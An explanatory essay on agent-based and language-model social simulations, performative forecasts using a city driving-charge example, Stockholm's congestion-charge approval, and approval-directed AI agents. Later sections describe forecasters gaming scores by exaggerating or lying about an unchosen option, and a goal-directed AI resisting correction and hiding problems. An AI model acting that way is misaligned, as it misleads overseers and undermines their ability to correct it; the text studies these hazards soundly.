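The pattern of segregation can depend on very small differences in preferences. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) describes an earlier proof for people arranged in a ring. If everyone wants at least half their neighbours to be like them, the length of the segregated stretches grows in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood. If everyone wants only 49%, the length grows exponentially with neighbourhood size, so slightly more tolerant people can end up far more segregated. No survey measures preferences precisely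 enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Building an agent-based model

Schelling's row is a very simple agent-based model. The street-by-street traffic simulation described at the beginning is a larger one, and the officials would build it in five steps:

1. They create the agents, here households, and match their incomes and cars to the census.
2. They write the rules. A commuter might switch to the bus after a week in which it would have been the better option.
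3. They specify how agents affect one another. For traffic this happens mostly on the roads, while a model of protest needs a network of who talks to whom.
4. They calibrate the model by adjusting the numbers that nobody has measured, such as what drivers would pay to save ten minutes, until simulated traffic matches today's counts. They keep some of the counts back as a test.
5. They run the model many times with different random numbers.

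The repeated runs matter because the same model can produce very different results by chance, just as the same song's popularity varied by chance in the Music Lab experiment. Suppose a protest draws almost nobody in 70 of 100 runs and 10,000 people in the other 30. The average is about 3,000 people, a turnout that occurs in none of the runs. The council should plan for a 30% chance of a 10,000-person protest.

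The officials should also check how much the result depends on numbers they are unsure of. Ten such numbers with three plausible values each give 59,049 combinations, and simulating each combination 100 times would take almost 6 million runs.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, turned this approach into a standard for explanation: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." By this standard, explaining a city's segregation requires showing how people who follow simple local rules could produce it from a mixed start. Showing that a segregated city would stay segregated is not enough.

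He illustrates the approach with the Artificial Anasazi project, which simulated the households of a valley in Arizona from the year 800 to 1300, when its inhabitants left. The researchers reconstructed the rainfall, water and soil for each year, and gave the simulated households rules for choosing homes and farmland. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300. But it was generally too large, and some households remained when the real valley was empty. This suggested that the valley could still have fed some people, and that its inhabitants left partly for social reasons.

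A successful match would have been harder to interpret, because many sets of rules can produce the same pattern. Epstein accepts this and mentions a computer procedure that draws a convincing fern, but not in the way ferns grow. It starts with the tip, then adds a few outer branches, then a piece of root. In his view, rules that produce a pattern are only a candidate explanation, and researchers have to choose between candidates by studying individual behaviour.

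In his model of segregation, for example, Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, either of which can also segregate a city. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short commentary, says the model is extremely beautiful but has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

Suppose one model of the driving charge predicts that the poorest fifth of drivers will stop driving into the centre and everyone else will carry on as before. Another predicts that all drivers will give up a fifth of their trips. If everyone used to drive equally often, both models predict a 20% fall in traffic, so counting cars can't distinguish them. But if the council then exempts the poorest fifth from the charge, the first model predicts no fall, while the second still predicts a fall of 16%. The officials could find out which model is right by checking whose cars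 still enter the centre before they grant the exemption.

### Caution in an epidemic

In epidemic models, a single reaction can greatly change the outcome. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others when nobody is immune or taking precautions. One case then leads to about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If people hear about the outbreak and take precautions that prevent 40% of infections, each case leads to 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 58 new cases.

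A modeller can ignore this caution, treat it as a fixed effect of official rules, or let it rise and fall with the number of infections. In the third case, people stay at home as cases rise and go out again as cases fall, which can produce several waves. A model that ignores caution estimates what would happen if nobody reacted, so it doesn't forecast the actual death toll. If people do react and far fewer die than the model estimated, it may still have been right about the disease.

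A model can include caution without simulating individual people. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, notes that a few equations for the whole population can produce the same infection curve as an agent-based model, and may be enough for someone who needs only the total. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists used such equations to estimate what share of people had to be immune for the disease to die out. For the disease above, the simplest version gives 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. The equations did not show how to persuade frightened or misinformed people to get vaccinated, which Epstein argues requires a model of individuals.

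### What language models replace

In an ordinary agent-based model, the researcher has to write people's caution as a rule, such as "stay at home if more than 1% of the district is ill". With a language model, the researcher can instead describe a person and a situation and ask what the person does next. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations of this kind, including one in which agents decided for themselves whether to stay at home during an epidemic.

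This removes the need for hand-written rules about decisions, but simulating a society requires more than decisions. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, break each step of a simulation into parts, including what each agent sees, which agents act, and how their actions change the surroundings. The researcher must also choose the starting conditions. A language model supplies only the agents' actions and perhaps their changing beliefs.

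All these other parts would affect a simulation of the driving charge:

- Information. If every prompt mentions the charge, the whole city knows about it on the first day. Real residents may learn about it from a neighbour or from their first bill.
- Timing. Suppose 1,000 drivers see that a side street is empty. If they all choose at once, they may all take it and jam it. If they choose one after another and see the queues, they will spread out.
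- Institutions. If simulated buses never fill up and nobody evades the charge, switching to the bus will look easier than it is.
- Numbers. If one resident in 10,000 would organise a protest, a random sample of 1,000 agents has only a 10% chance of including such a person.

One objection is that detailed rules for all this would bring back the rigidity of older models, with language models only describing the results. Li and Tao reply that without written rules, the assumptions remain hidden in the prompts and software, where they are harder to check. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how to divide the work between language models and written rules as a central design question.

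Interaction can also magnify the errors of individual agents. Larooij and Törnberg discuss a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed other users' likes and dislikes more readily than people do. If residents copy one another with a k of 0.25 but the agents do so with a k of 0.5, a direct effect of 24% grows to 32% among residents and 48% in the simulation.

Too little spread can cause the opposite error. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites reviews that found agents converging towards an average persona. If all 100 simulated residents had roughly the average threshold for joining the protest, about 50, nobody would start it. The simulation would predict no protest when all 100 real residents would join one, even though its average threshold was correct.

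### How researchers check simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg found 35 papers in which several language-model agents represent people and interact. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective. The papers' own researchers, paid raters or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable, or the researchers argued that it resembled a familiar social pattern. Fifteen papers offered no other kind. Most relied on a single run, and none tested thoroughly how the results depended on the settings.

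Comparisons with real data were also often irrelevant to a study's purpose. Several teams built simulated social networks to study how a platform's design affects its users, but checked whether the agents' posts read like real ones. When users reply and to whom matters more for studying the effects of design. A simulated city could likewise contain convincing complaints about the charge and still be wrong about who stops driving.

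The review covers papers up to March 2025, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* still described validation methods as "nascent" in October 2026.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) call for a different check, testing whether a result holds after changes that should not matter. They had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They gave the agents the same persona throughout, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but wrote it as a paragraph, a list of points or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the layout alone shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by only one point with another model.

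They recommend stricter checks for stronger claims. A team that uses a simulation to come up with ideas should at least try another prompt, random seed or model. A team that recommends a policy should also vary the agents' memory, the network and the rules of interaction. These checks can show that a result is fragile, but a stable result may still be wrong, because every version could rest on the same mistaken assumption about how people behave.

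Even when a simulation matches an observed pattern stably and accurately, many different rules could produce that same pattern. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but they do not show how people multiply. A good record of predictions may be enough for situations already observed, but a new intervention has no such record, so one needs reasons to think that the simulation produces its results in roughly the way people do. This is especially hard to judge with language models, because a model might reproduce a familiar pattern from its training text instead of generating it through the agents' interactions.

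The same caution applies to simulated experiments. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, imagine 1,000 online discussions simulated with and without a program that replies to rude messages. Harassment breaks out in 8% of discussions with the program and 30% without it. If the program never causes harassment, it would have prevented 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 73%, of the outbreaks that occur without it. But this figure describes the simulator, and if the real rate without the program were 10% rather than 30%, the share would be only 20%. The researchers therefore consider a simulator good enough only if both of its rates are close to the real ones.

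### Predicting movement during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rare chance to check simulated reactions to policy against a detailed record. Governments changed their rules often, and Google published daily figures on how far visits to shops, workplaces and other places had risen or fallen from pre-pandemic levels. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) uses these figures for the United Arab Emirates. Its "social digital twin" is a set of invented personas meant to represent a population, not a copy of any real person.

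Ten personas differed in traits such as nationality, occupation and fear of risk. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each persona and an index of how strict the government's rules were on a given date, and the model estimated how likely the person was to go to work, use public transport and so on. They averaged the ten answers and converted the averages to Google's units with a linear formula for each category, fitted to data from April 2020 to March 2021. They tested the predictions on ten dates from October 2021 onwards.

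The baseline was a conventional machine-learning model that used date information and the current and past strictness of the rules. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Category | Baseline | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
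| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Koaik and colleagues report a 20.7% improvement in average error over the baseline. All of it comes from the workplace category, where the baseline failed badly. Without that category, the language model's average error is 29.4 points, higher than the baseline's 24.9. The researchers also list a simpler baseline, which predicts that each day will be like the one before, but give no results for it.

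Much of the accuracy depended on the translation rule. Without it, the average error was 78.3 points. Gemini 2.0 was also released years after the test period, so its training text may have described how people behaved in late 2021. The test was therefore not truly out-of-sample.

The simulation accounts for caution only indirectly, because the prompts included the date and the strictness of the rules but no infection figures. The personas could react to a rise in cases only through what the model had learned about that time. They also could not react to one another, because the researchers just averaged their answers. The study therefore tests a small simulated sample with a correction and does not show whether simulated interaction improves a forecast.

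Koaik and colleagues suggest using the same method for charges on driving. Their results give the city little reason to expect the method to beat a conventional model, particularly for public transport, where the language model's error was over 50 points.

### Optimising taxes in a simulated society

If a simulation can predict reactions to a policy, a planner can also use it to search for the best policy. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, did this with income tax. They created 100 workers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and drew their skills from American census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work and earned

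income = skill × hours

The same language model also played a planner, which set the tax rates, waited for the workers to adapt, and then adjusted the rates. The planner aimed to maximise total welfare, in which workers with low incomes counted for more. The researchers defined each worker's welfare by a formula that rewards income after tax and penalises long hours. One version also subtracts a penalty if the language model judges that the worker would be dissatisfied with the taxes.

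In this version, the planner's taxes raised total welfare by 93% compared with current US federal rates. A benchmark based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's tax theory, which the researchers found by trying small changes to the rates, raised it by 114%. The benchmark also did better in a simpler version with three tax brackets, although the paper's abstract claims that the planner's taxes improve on Saez's.

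The experiment shows that a language model can find much better taxes by trial and error when it is given a definition of "better" and a simulated society to test them on. It does not show that these taxes would help Americans, because the welfare gain, like the GDP gain described earlier, occurred only in simulation. Karten and colleagues never compared the simulated workers' hours with those of real people after a tax change. The simulated workers also had fixed skills and adapted fully within each tax year, whereas a real engineer might respond to higher taxes years later by retiring early or moving abroad. The best tax also depends on the welfare formula, which is a moral choice that simulation cannot settle.

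One useful test would be to simulate a past tax reform that the language model could not have read about, and compare the simulated workers' change in working hours with the real change. A city could run the same test with a past increase in parking fees before using a program to search for the best driving charge.

### Exploring possibilities

Some uses of a simulated society require much less accuracy than forecasting does. A forecast has to give the right probability, but one plausible run may be enough to show that something could go wrong. If a run shows everyone leaving a stadium by the same gate because of a badly worded announcement, the organisers can rewrite the announcement without knowing how likely the jam was.

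For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency team from May 2024 to August 2025 to simulate a graduation ceremony. The simulation eventually had 13,000 agents, who moved through the crowd and talked to one another during different emergencies. The team used the results to plan volunteer training, evacuation procedures and changes to infrastructure, not as forecasts.

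The team began with situations it could check against reality, which helped it judge what to trust. Mistakes in early versions were also useful, because staff who saw them explained things about people's roles and relationships that nobody had written down. The researchers could then add this knowledge to the next version.

The study shows that a simulation can change how an organisation prepares, but it doesn't show that people would be safer in an emergency. Discussing the same scenarios around a table might have produced some of the same ideas. Still, the researchers had good reasons to try a simulation like this one, because experimenting with a real emergency would be unethical, and models of physical movement leave out how people interpret an announcement or whom they trust.

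*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can make this kind of exploration easier. Policymakers can intervene in a running simulation, look at individual agents' reasons and compare the futures that follow. A transport official could add a bus strike in the second week of the charge and see which districts run into trouble. The official should then ask people who know those districts whether the trouble is realistic.

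Larooij and Törnberg point out that very simple models can also reveal overlooked mechanisms and are easier to understand. Schelling's row of Xs and Os is useful because a reader can follow every move. In a simulation with 13,000 language-model agents, it may be hard to tell which of the many assumptions caused a surprising result. The extra complexity is most worthwhile when the mechanism depends on language, as when people interpret an ambiguous announcement.

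### When an average will do

The city can ignore interaction if people will hardly react to one another before the outcome occurs. For example, if it polls residents next week about a charge that few of them have discussed, k is close to zero, and the city can predict each resident's answer separately and add up the predictions.

A model can also make accurate predictions without simulating how people influence one another if its data already include the effects of that influence. Traffic counts from cities with a driving charge reflect both the drivers who stopped driving and those who came back when the roads cleared. A regression on these counts estimates the charge's total effect on traffic, as long as those cities are similar enough to the one being studied. Adding a simulation of the returning drivers to that estimate would count them twice.

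Interaction becomes important when the city goes from a trial with a few hundred drivers, which barely changes traffic, to a charge for everyone. It also matters when the policy works through other people's behaviour, for instance if the city tells residents how many of their neighbours have switched to the bus. It matters most when k is close to 1. With a direct effect of 2%, raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total effect from 10% to 20%, so a small error in measuring how people influence one another can make the forecast badly wrong.

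A model can include interaction without simulating every resident. To predict total traffic, d and k may be enough, and the officials could estimate k from how traffic changed when a new road or bus lane altered driving times. They need individual agents when it matters who reacts to whom, for example to predict which side streets will fill up or whether a protest could spread beyond the district where it starts.

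## Forecasts that change what people do

The officials' traffic model still leaves out the effect of the forecast itself. Suppose they correctly calculate that, without a published forecast, 70,000 cars would enter the centre on the first Monday of the charge. If they publish this figure, some drivers will expect queues and take the bus, and only 55,000 cars will come. Keeping the figure secret does not solve the problem if the officials act on it themselves, for example by putting on extra buses.

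A forecast like this is self-defeating, while a self-fulfilling forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a medical example of each. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents this. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the hospital's records, the readmission forecast looks wrong although it helped the patient, and the forecast of death looks accurate even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

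The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 book that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to any forecast they believe and so make it fail. Revising the forecast doesn't obviously help, because if the officials allow for the reaction and publish 55,000, drivers will react to that number instead. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on without end. Unlike the Lucas critique, which concerns reactions to a new policy, Morgenstern's problem arises even if the policy stays the same.

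### A forecast that comes true

In 1954, Herbert Simon answered this argument for election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani answered it for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers treat the outcome as a function of the published forecast and look for a forecast that matches the outcome it produces, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*.

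Suppose that, in thousands of cars,

traffic = 90 − 0.5 × published forecast

A forecast of 70 leads to traffic of 55, and a forecast of 55 leads to 62.5. To find a forecast F that comes true, the officials set the two sides equal:

F = 90 − 0.5F, so F = 60

If they publish 60,000, drivers react and 60,000 cars come. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Comparing the lowest and highest possible forecasts shows why a fixed point must exist. Suppose the roads can carry at most 100,000 cars. Traffic cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100,000. So as the officials' forecast rises from 0 to 100,000, traffic minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If traffic changes continuously with the forecast, the difference must be zero for at least one forecast in that range. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends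 this result to forecasts of many quantities at once, such as the traffic on every road. Real traffic comes in whole cars, but a jump of one car would make the forecast wrong by at most one car.

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the officials can calculate it only if they know how drivers will react, including, as Palacio-Vera points out, how many will believe the forecast. Suppose half the drivers ignore it and behave as they would have without one. With no forecast, 70,000 cars would have come, so traffic in thousands of cars is now the average of 70 and 90 − 0.5F, or 80 − 0.25F. A forecast of 60,000 now leads to 65,000 cars, and the correct forecast is 64,000.

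Whether people believe a forecast may matter less once they have learned from experience. Palacio-Vera models people who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and who revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough such people, a forecaster can publish a correct forecast without knowing how many people believe it. In the example, drivers who ignore the forecast but remember yesterday's traffic will also settle at 60,000 cars a day.

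### A model that contains itself

A complete model of the city would seem to need a copy of itself. It has to include drivers who read its forecast, so it also has to include the model that produces the forecast. That inner model has to include the drivers too, and so on.

The officials could work through these levels one at a time. If they start with a forecast of 80, the predicted traffic is 50. A forecast of 50 would lead to traffic of 65, and the next levels give 57.5, 61.25 and 59.375. The error halves each time, so the numbers approach 60. The officials can get the same answer in one step by solving the equation. They need to know how drivers respond to each number they might publish, which here takes only a simple formula, but they do not need a model of the forecasting model itself.

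Going level by level can fail even when the equation has a solution. If traffic were 150 − 1.5F, a forecast of 60 would still come true. But starting from 80, the next predictions would be 30 and 105, each 1.5 times as far from 60 as the one before. So Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions does not prove that a correct forecast is impossible.

The shortcut works only if people react to the published number itself. If they also react to how the officials arrived at it, for instance because they distrust simulations, the formula has to include that reaction.

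### When no single forecast is correct

The argument for a fixed point fails if the reaction to a forecast jumps at some value. Suppose drivers never see the forecast, but officials restrict cars whenever it exceeds 70,000, which cuts traffic from 80,000 cars to 50,000. No forecast can then be correct, however much the forecaster knows about the city, because any forecast up to 70,000 is too low and any forecast above it is too high.

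Thresholds like this are common in government, where a forecast often triggers a policy measure, but there are other obstacles. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can get around the jump by choosing between two forecasts at random. Suppose the forecast is 70,000 on two days out of three, on average, and 70,001 on the other. Traffic is 80,000 when the forecast is 70,000 and 50,000 when it is 70,001, so it averages 70,000. Each forecast is wrong by at least 10,000, but the errors nearly cancel out over time.

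Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that something like this is always possible. The paper concerns outcome-performative prediction, in which a forecast can change the outcome but not the facts it was based on. For example, a forecast of heart disease may lead a patient to get treatment, but it cannot change how much the patient has smoked.

Perdomo's standard of success is multicalibration. If a forecast of traffic jams is calibrated, jams occur on 30% of the days when it gives a 30% chance of one. A multicalibrated forecast also meets this standard within each group of days on a chosen list, such as rainy days or school holidays.

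To achieve this, the forecaster keeps a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Before each new forecast, they total the past errors separately for each probability they could publish, giving more weight to similar forecasts made in similar circumstances. If forecasts near 40% have been too low and forecasts near 50% too high, the errors balance somewhere in between, and the forecaster publishes that value. This prevents errors in the same direction from piling up. The method works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also works when people merely react to the forecast. After many rounds, the forecaster handles each new case by randomly picking one of the rules used so far. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

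Unlike the 1954 approach, this method does not require the forecaster to know how people react, and it works even if a small change in the forecast can change their reactions sharply. But it requires many rounds of publishing forecasts and observing what follows. The city could use it to forecast daily traffic, but not the effect of the charge, which will be introduced only once.

### Accurate on average and useless on the day

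The forecaster who alternates between 70,000 and 70,001 is right on average but tells a driver nothing about today's traffic. Perdomo gives an extreme example of this problem. Suppose people nearly always do what the forecast leads them to expect, so that the chance of a large protest is

- the published probability plus one percentage point, if the published probability is at most 50%
- the published probability minus one percentage point, if it is higher

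No single probability is correct. A forecaster who randomly publishes either 50% or slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, because a protest happens about half the time. But the forecast explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for predicting a coin toss. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the chance of a protest would be 1% and the expected squared error 0.01. Publishing 100% would also give an expected squared error of 0.01.

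Researchers call the 50% forecast performatively stable because no other forecast would have better fitted the outcomes that followed it, so the forecaster sees no reason to change it. A performatively optimal forecast has the smallest error on the outcomes it would itself produce. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal in this sense because they make the future easier to predict.

The forecast with the lowest expected error can misstate the probability even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose people are more willing to join a protest when they expect others to come, and the chance of a large protest is 30% plus half the published probability. A forecast of 60% is then correct and has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to only 80%, but its expected squared error is 0.20. A forecaster paid to minimize squared error would therefore publish 100%, overstating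 the chance by 20 percentage points.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that this is a general problem. The usual scoring rules reward honesty when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions. For a yes-or-no question, a scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, but the penalty for the same error then varies enormously from one probability to another. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this closeness.

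They also describe training methods that avoid the incentive to exaggerate. At each step, the forecaster treats the last outcome as given and adjusts the forecast to fit it. In the protest example, the forecast would move from 100% to 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and eventually to the honest 60%. The 60% forecast has a larger error than the 100% forecast, but the council would probably prefer it because the 100% forecast makes a protest more likely.

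### Forecasting each decision separately

If officials restrict cars above a threshold, the forecaster can predict 50,000 cars with the restriction and 80,000 without it. Both forecasts remain correct whatever the officials decide after reading them. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures separately for different levels of emissions.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that such conditional forecasts solve the problem of the forecast's influence if it affects traffic only through the decision and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the traffic. They also prove that if the forecaster knows only what influences what, and not how, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when these two conditions hold.

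Hidden factors have to be excluded because they can make traffic under restrictions related to the forecast, even if no driver has seen the forecast. Suppose the police tell the officials about football matches that the forecaster doesn't know about. If the officials restrict cars despite a low forecast, they have probably heard about a match, so more cars will come than on other days with restrictions. The forecaster can fix this by including the matches in the conditions.

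The forecast also affects traffic directly if the city publishes it and drivers react. The forecaster can then combine the two methods, making a separate forecast for each decision to account for the officials' sudden change at the threshold and using fixed points to account for the drivers' gradual reaction. Suppose drivers' reactions give traffic, in thousands, of 75 − 0.5F with restrictions and 120 − 0.5F without them. The fixed points are 50 and 80, so the forecaster can publish forecasts of 50,000 with restrictions and 80,000 without them.

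Another option is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who chose forecast periods too short for new public health measures to have much effect. The city could likewise predict tomorrow's traffic after the deadline for imposing restrictions, but the forecast would come too late to help anyone decide whether to impose them.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because the council sees only the result of the option it chooses, so a forecaster can sometimes score better by lying. Boeken and colleagues, adapting an earlier example, consider two options with success rates of 50% and 25%. Suppose these are a bus lane and a one-way system, and the council picks whichever has the higher forecast. With honest forecasts, it chooses the bus lane, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports only 20% for the bus lane,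 the council chooses the one-way system. The forecast for that option is honest and has an expected squared error of only 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie about the bus lane.

The council could instead reward the forecaster for how well the chosen option turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the options, or the forecaster may again gain by steering the council towards the more predictable one.

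### Several correct forecasts

When a higher forecast always leads to less traffic, there can be only one fixed point. When people do what they expect others to do, there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank may fail. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own, and the actual chance of a run is

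p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster who chooses among them by accuracy will reject 60% but has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though the bank's customers have a clear reason to prefer 10%.

Adjusting the forecast step by step does not avoid the choice. If the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the chance that results from publishing it, it ends up at 10% when it starts at 55%, and at 90% when it starts at 65%. The starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

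The city could face the same situation with protests against the charge. Suppose that forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a mass protest would each be correct if people believed them. The council could then make a mass protest unlikely by publishing 10%, and the organisers would have just as good a reason to publish 90% to make it likely.

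## What it means to predict approval

An AI system that drafts plans for a city needs a standard for choosing among those the city could adopt. One possible standard is the approval of its overseer, which for the driving charge is the council's transport committee. A prediction that the committee will give a draft 8 out of 10 is vague because it doesn't specify whose score counts, what the members are scoring, when they score it and what they know by then.

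The timing and the members' knowledge largely determine how much a model has to simulate:

| Kind of approval | The committee's situation | What a model must simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Members skim a one-page summary | A glance: how these members react to the wording, the price and the party behind the plan |
| Considered judgement | Members study the draft for several hours and can ask questions | A deliberation: what they would ask, what they would find out and who would persuade whom |
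| Later endorsement | Members score the charge after living with it for three years | The consequences, and how three years of them change the members |

A system that predicts immediate ratings can ignore traffic. One that predicts considered judgements has to predict which traffic forecast the members would believe, even if that forecast is wrong. A system has to predict the traffic itself only if it is predicting later endorsement.

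Later endorsement is also the hardest to check. A committee can rate fifty summaries in an afternoon. It can also study a few randomly chosen drafts at length so that developers can compare its judgement with the system's prediction. But later endorsements take years, and they exist only for the draft the council adopts.

### Support for Stockholm's charge

Stockholm introduced a trial charge for drivers entering its inner city in January 2006. It stopped the charge before a referendum that September and brought it back the next year. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys with the referendum result. The survey figures below leave out people who answered "don't know".

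| Date | Would vote, or voted, for the charge |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| September 2006, referendum | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

Access Magazine (2016) gives slightly different figures for 2006, with 54% in the last poll during the trial and 52% in the referendum.

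The result also depended on whose approval counted. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, but only where polls had already found most people opposed to the charge. All the votes together show a majority against it, but they do not represent the region either.

Using a standard travel model, forecasters predicted that traffic across the boundary would fall by 16% during charging hours, close to the actual fall of 20%. The model could not predict that support for the charge would rise by 19 points within months.

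The surveys give little support to many commentators' assumption that residents had underestimated the benefits and changed their minds when the queues got shorter. Belief in the benefits rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Changes in self-interest don't explain the rise either, because support followed the same curve among people with and without cars. Among the drivers who paid most often, it rose from 15% to 53%.

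Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology, in which people without a settled view of a new policy borrow one from a familiar issue. Before the trial, politicians argued about the charge in moral terms, as a duty to the environment or as an unfair tax that broke an election promise. Afterwards, a referendum had supported the charge and its revenue was going to a new bypass, so people could see it as an ordinary technical measure. Another explanation is status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists, which favoured free roads before the trial and the charge afterwards.

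Two other studies point to status quo bias. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014) surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city's congestion charge began in 2013. It found that support rose mainly because of status quo bias, and not at all because the benefits were larger than expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities. Börjesson worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* adds that support fell slightly after Stockholm and Gothenburg revised their systems. This fits status quo bias, since a revision is also a change, but drivers also have a selfish reason to object to a higher charge.

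If status quo bias explains most of the rise, a city could predict later endorsement without simulating traffic, by taking its current polls and adding a correction learned from other cities. A detailed simulation of shorter queues and grateful drivers might miss the rise or predict it for the wrong reason.

The same bias makes later endorsement a poor guide to whether a charge is a good idea. Suppose half the residents would support the charge without this bias, and the bias makes 15% of residents switch to supporting whatever already exists. Support is then 35% before the charge and 65% after it. If the council never introduces the charge, 65% will go on preferring free roads. Whichever decision the council makes, 65% of residents will later approve of it, so the council can't use their approval to choose. Eliasson also asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to overrule voters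 on the grounds that the voters will be pleased afterwards.

Researchers need surveys from before and after an experience to learn how it changes approval, because people forget their earlier views. In 2006, 29% of respondents were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13% said so. A model trained on such recollections would underestimate how much people change their views.

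### Acting on predicted ratings

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building AI systems that choose actions by predicting approval. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent predicts the ratings.

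These ratings are judgements made after careful thought. Christiano suggested a few hours, because a judgement made after that long is close to real life, while very long reflection might change what a person cares about.

The ratings must reflect how good each action is, not only which is best. Suppose the agent can send buses over an old bridge or on a detour, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge would collapse. The overseer, an engineer, knows whether it would. If she rates the better option 1 and the other 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent chooses the bridge. If she instead rates a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and the detour 0.995, the bridge still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the agent chooses the detour.

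The usual alternative is to give a system a goal, such as less traffic, and let it find the means. Christiano's argument that approval is safer runs roughly as follows:

1. People will probably make mistakes when they specify what a powerful AI system should do.
2. A system that pursues a mistaken goal has a reason to resist correction and hide the problem, because correction would stop it from achieving that goal.
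3. An approval-directed agent accepts correction if it predicts that the overseer would rate this above resisting, as almost any overseer would.
4. Mistakes in the ratings therefore tend to cause poor work, not active opposition. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly and people will notice.
5. Developers can start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both gradually, without having to define a perfect goal first.

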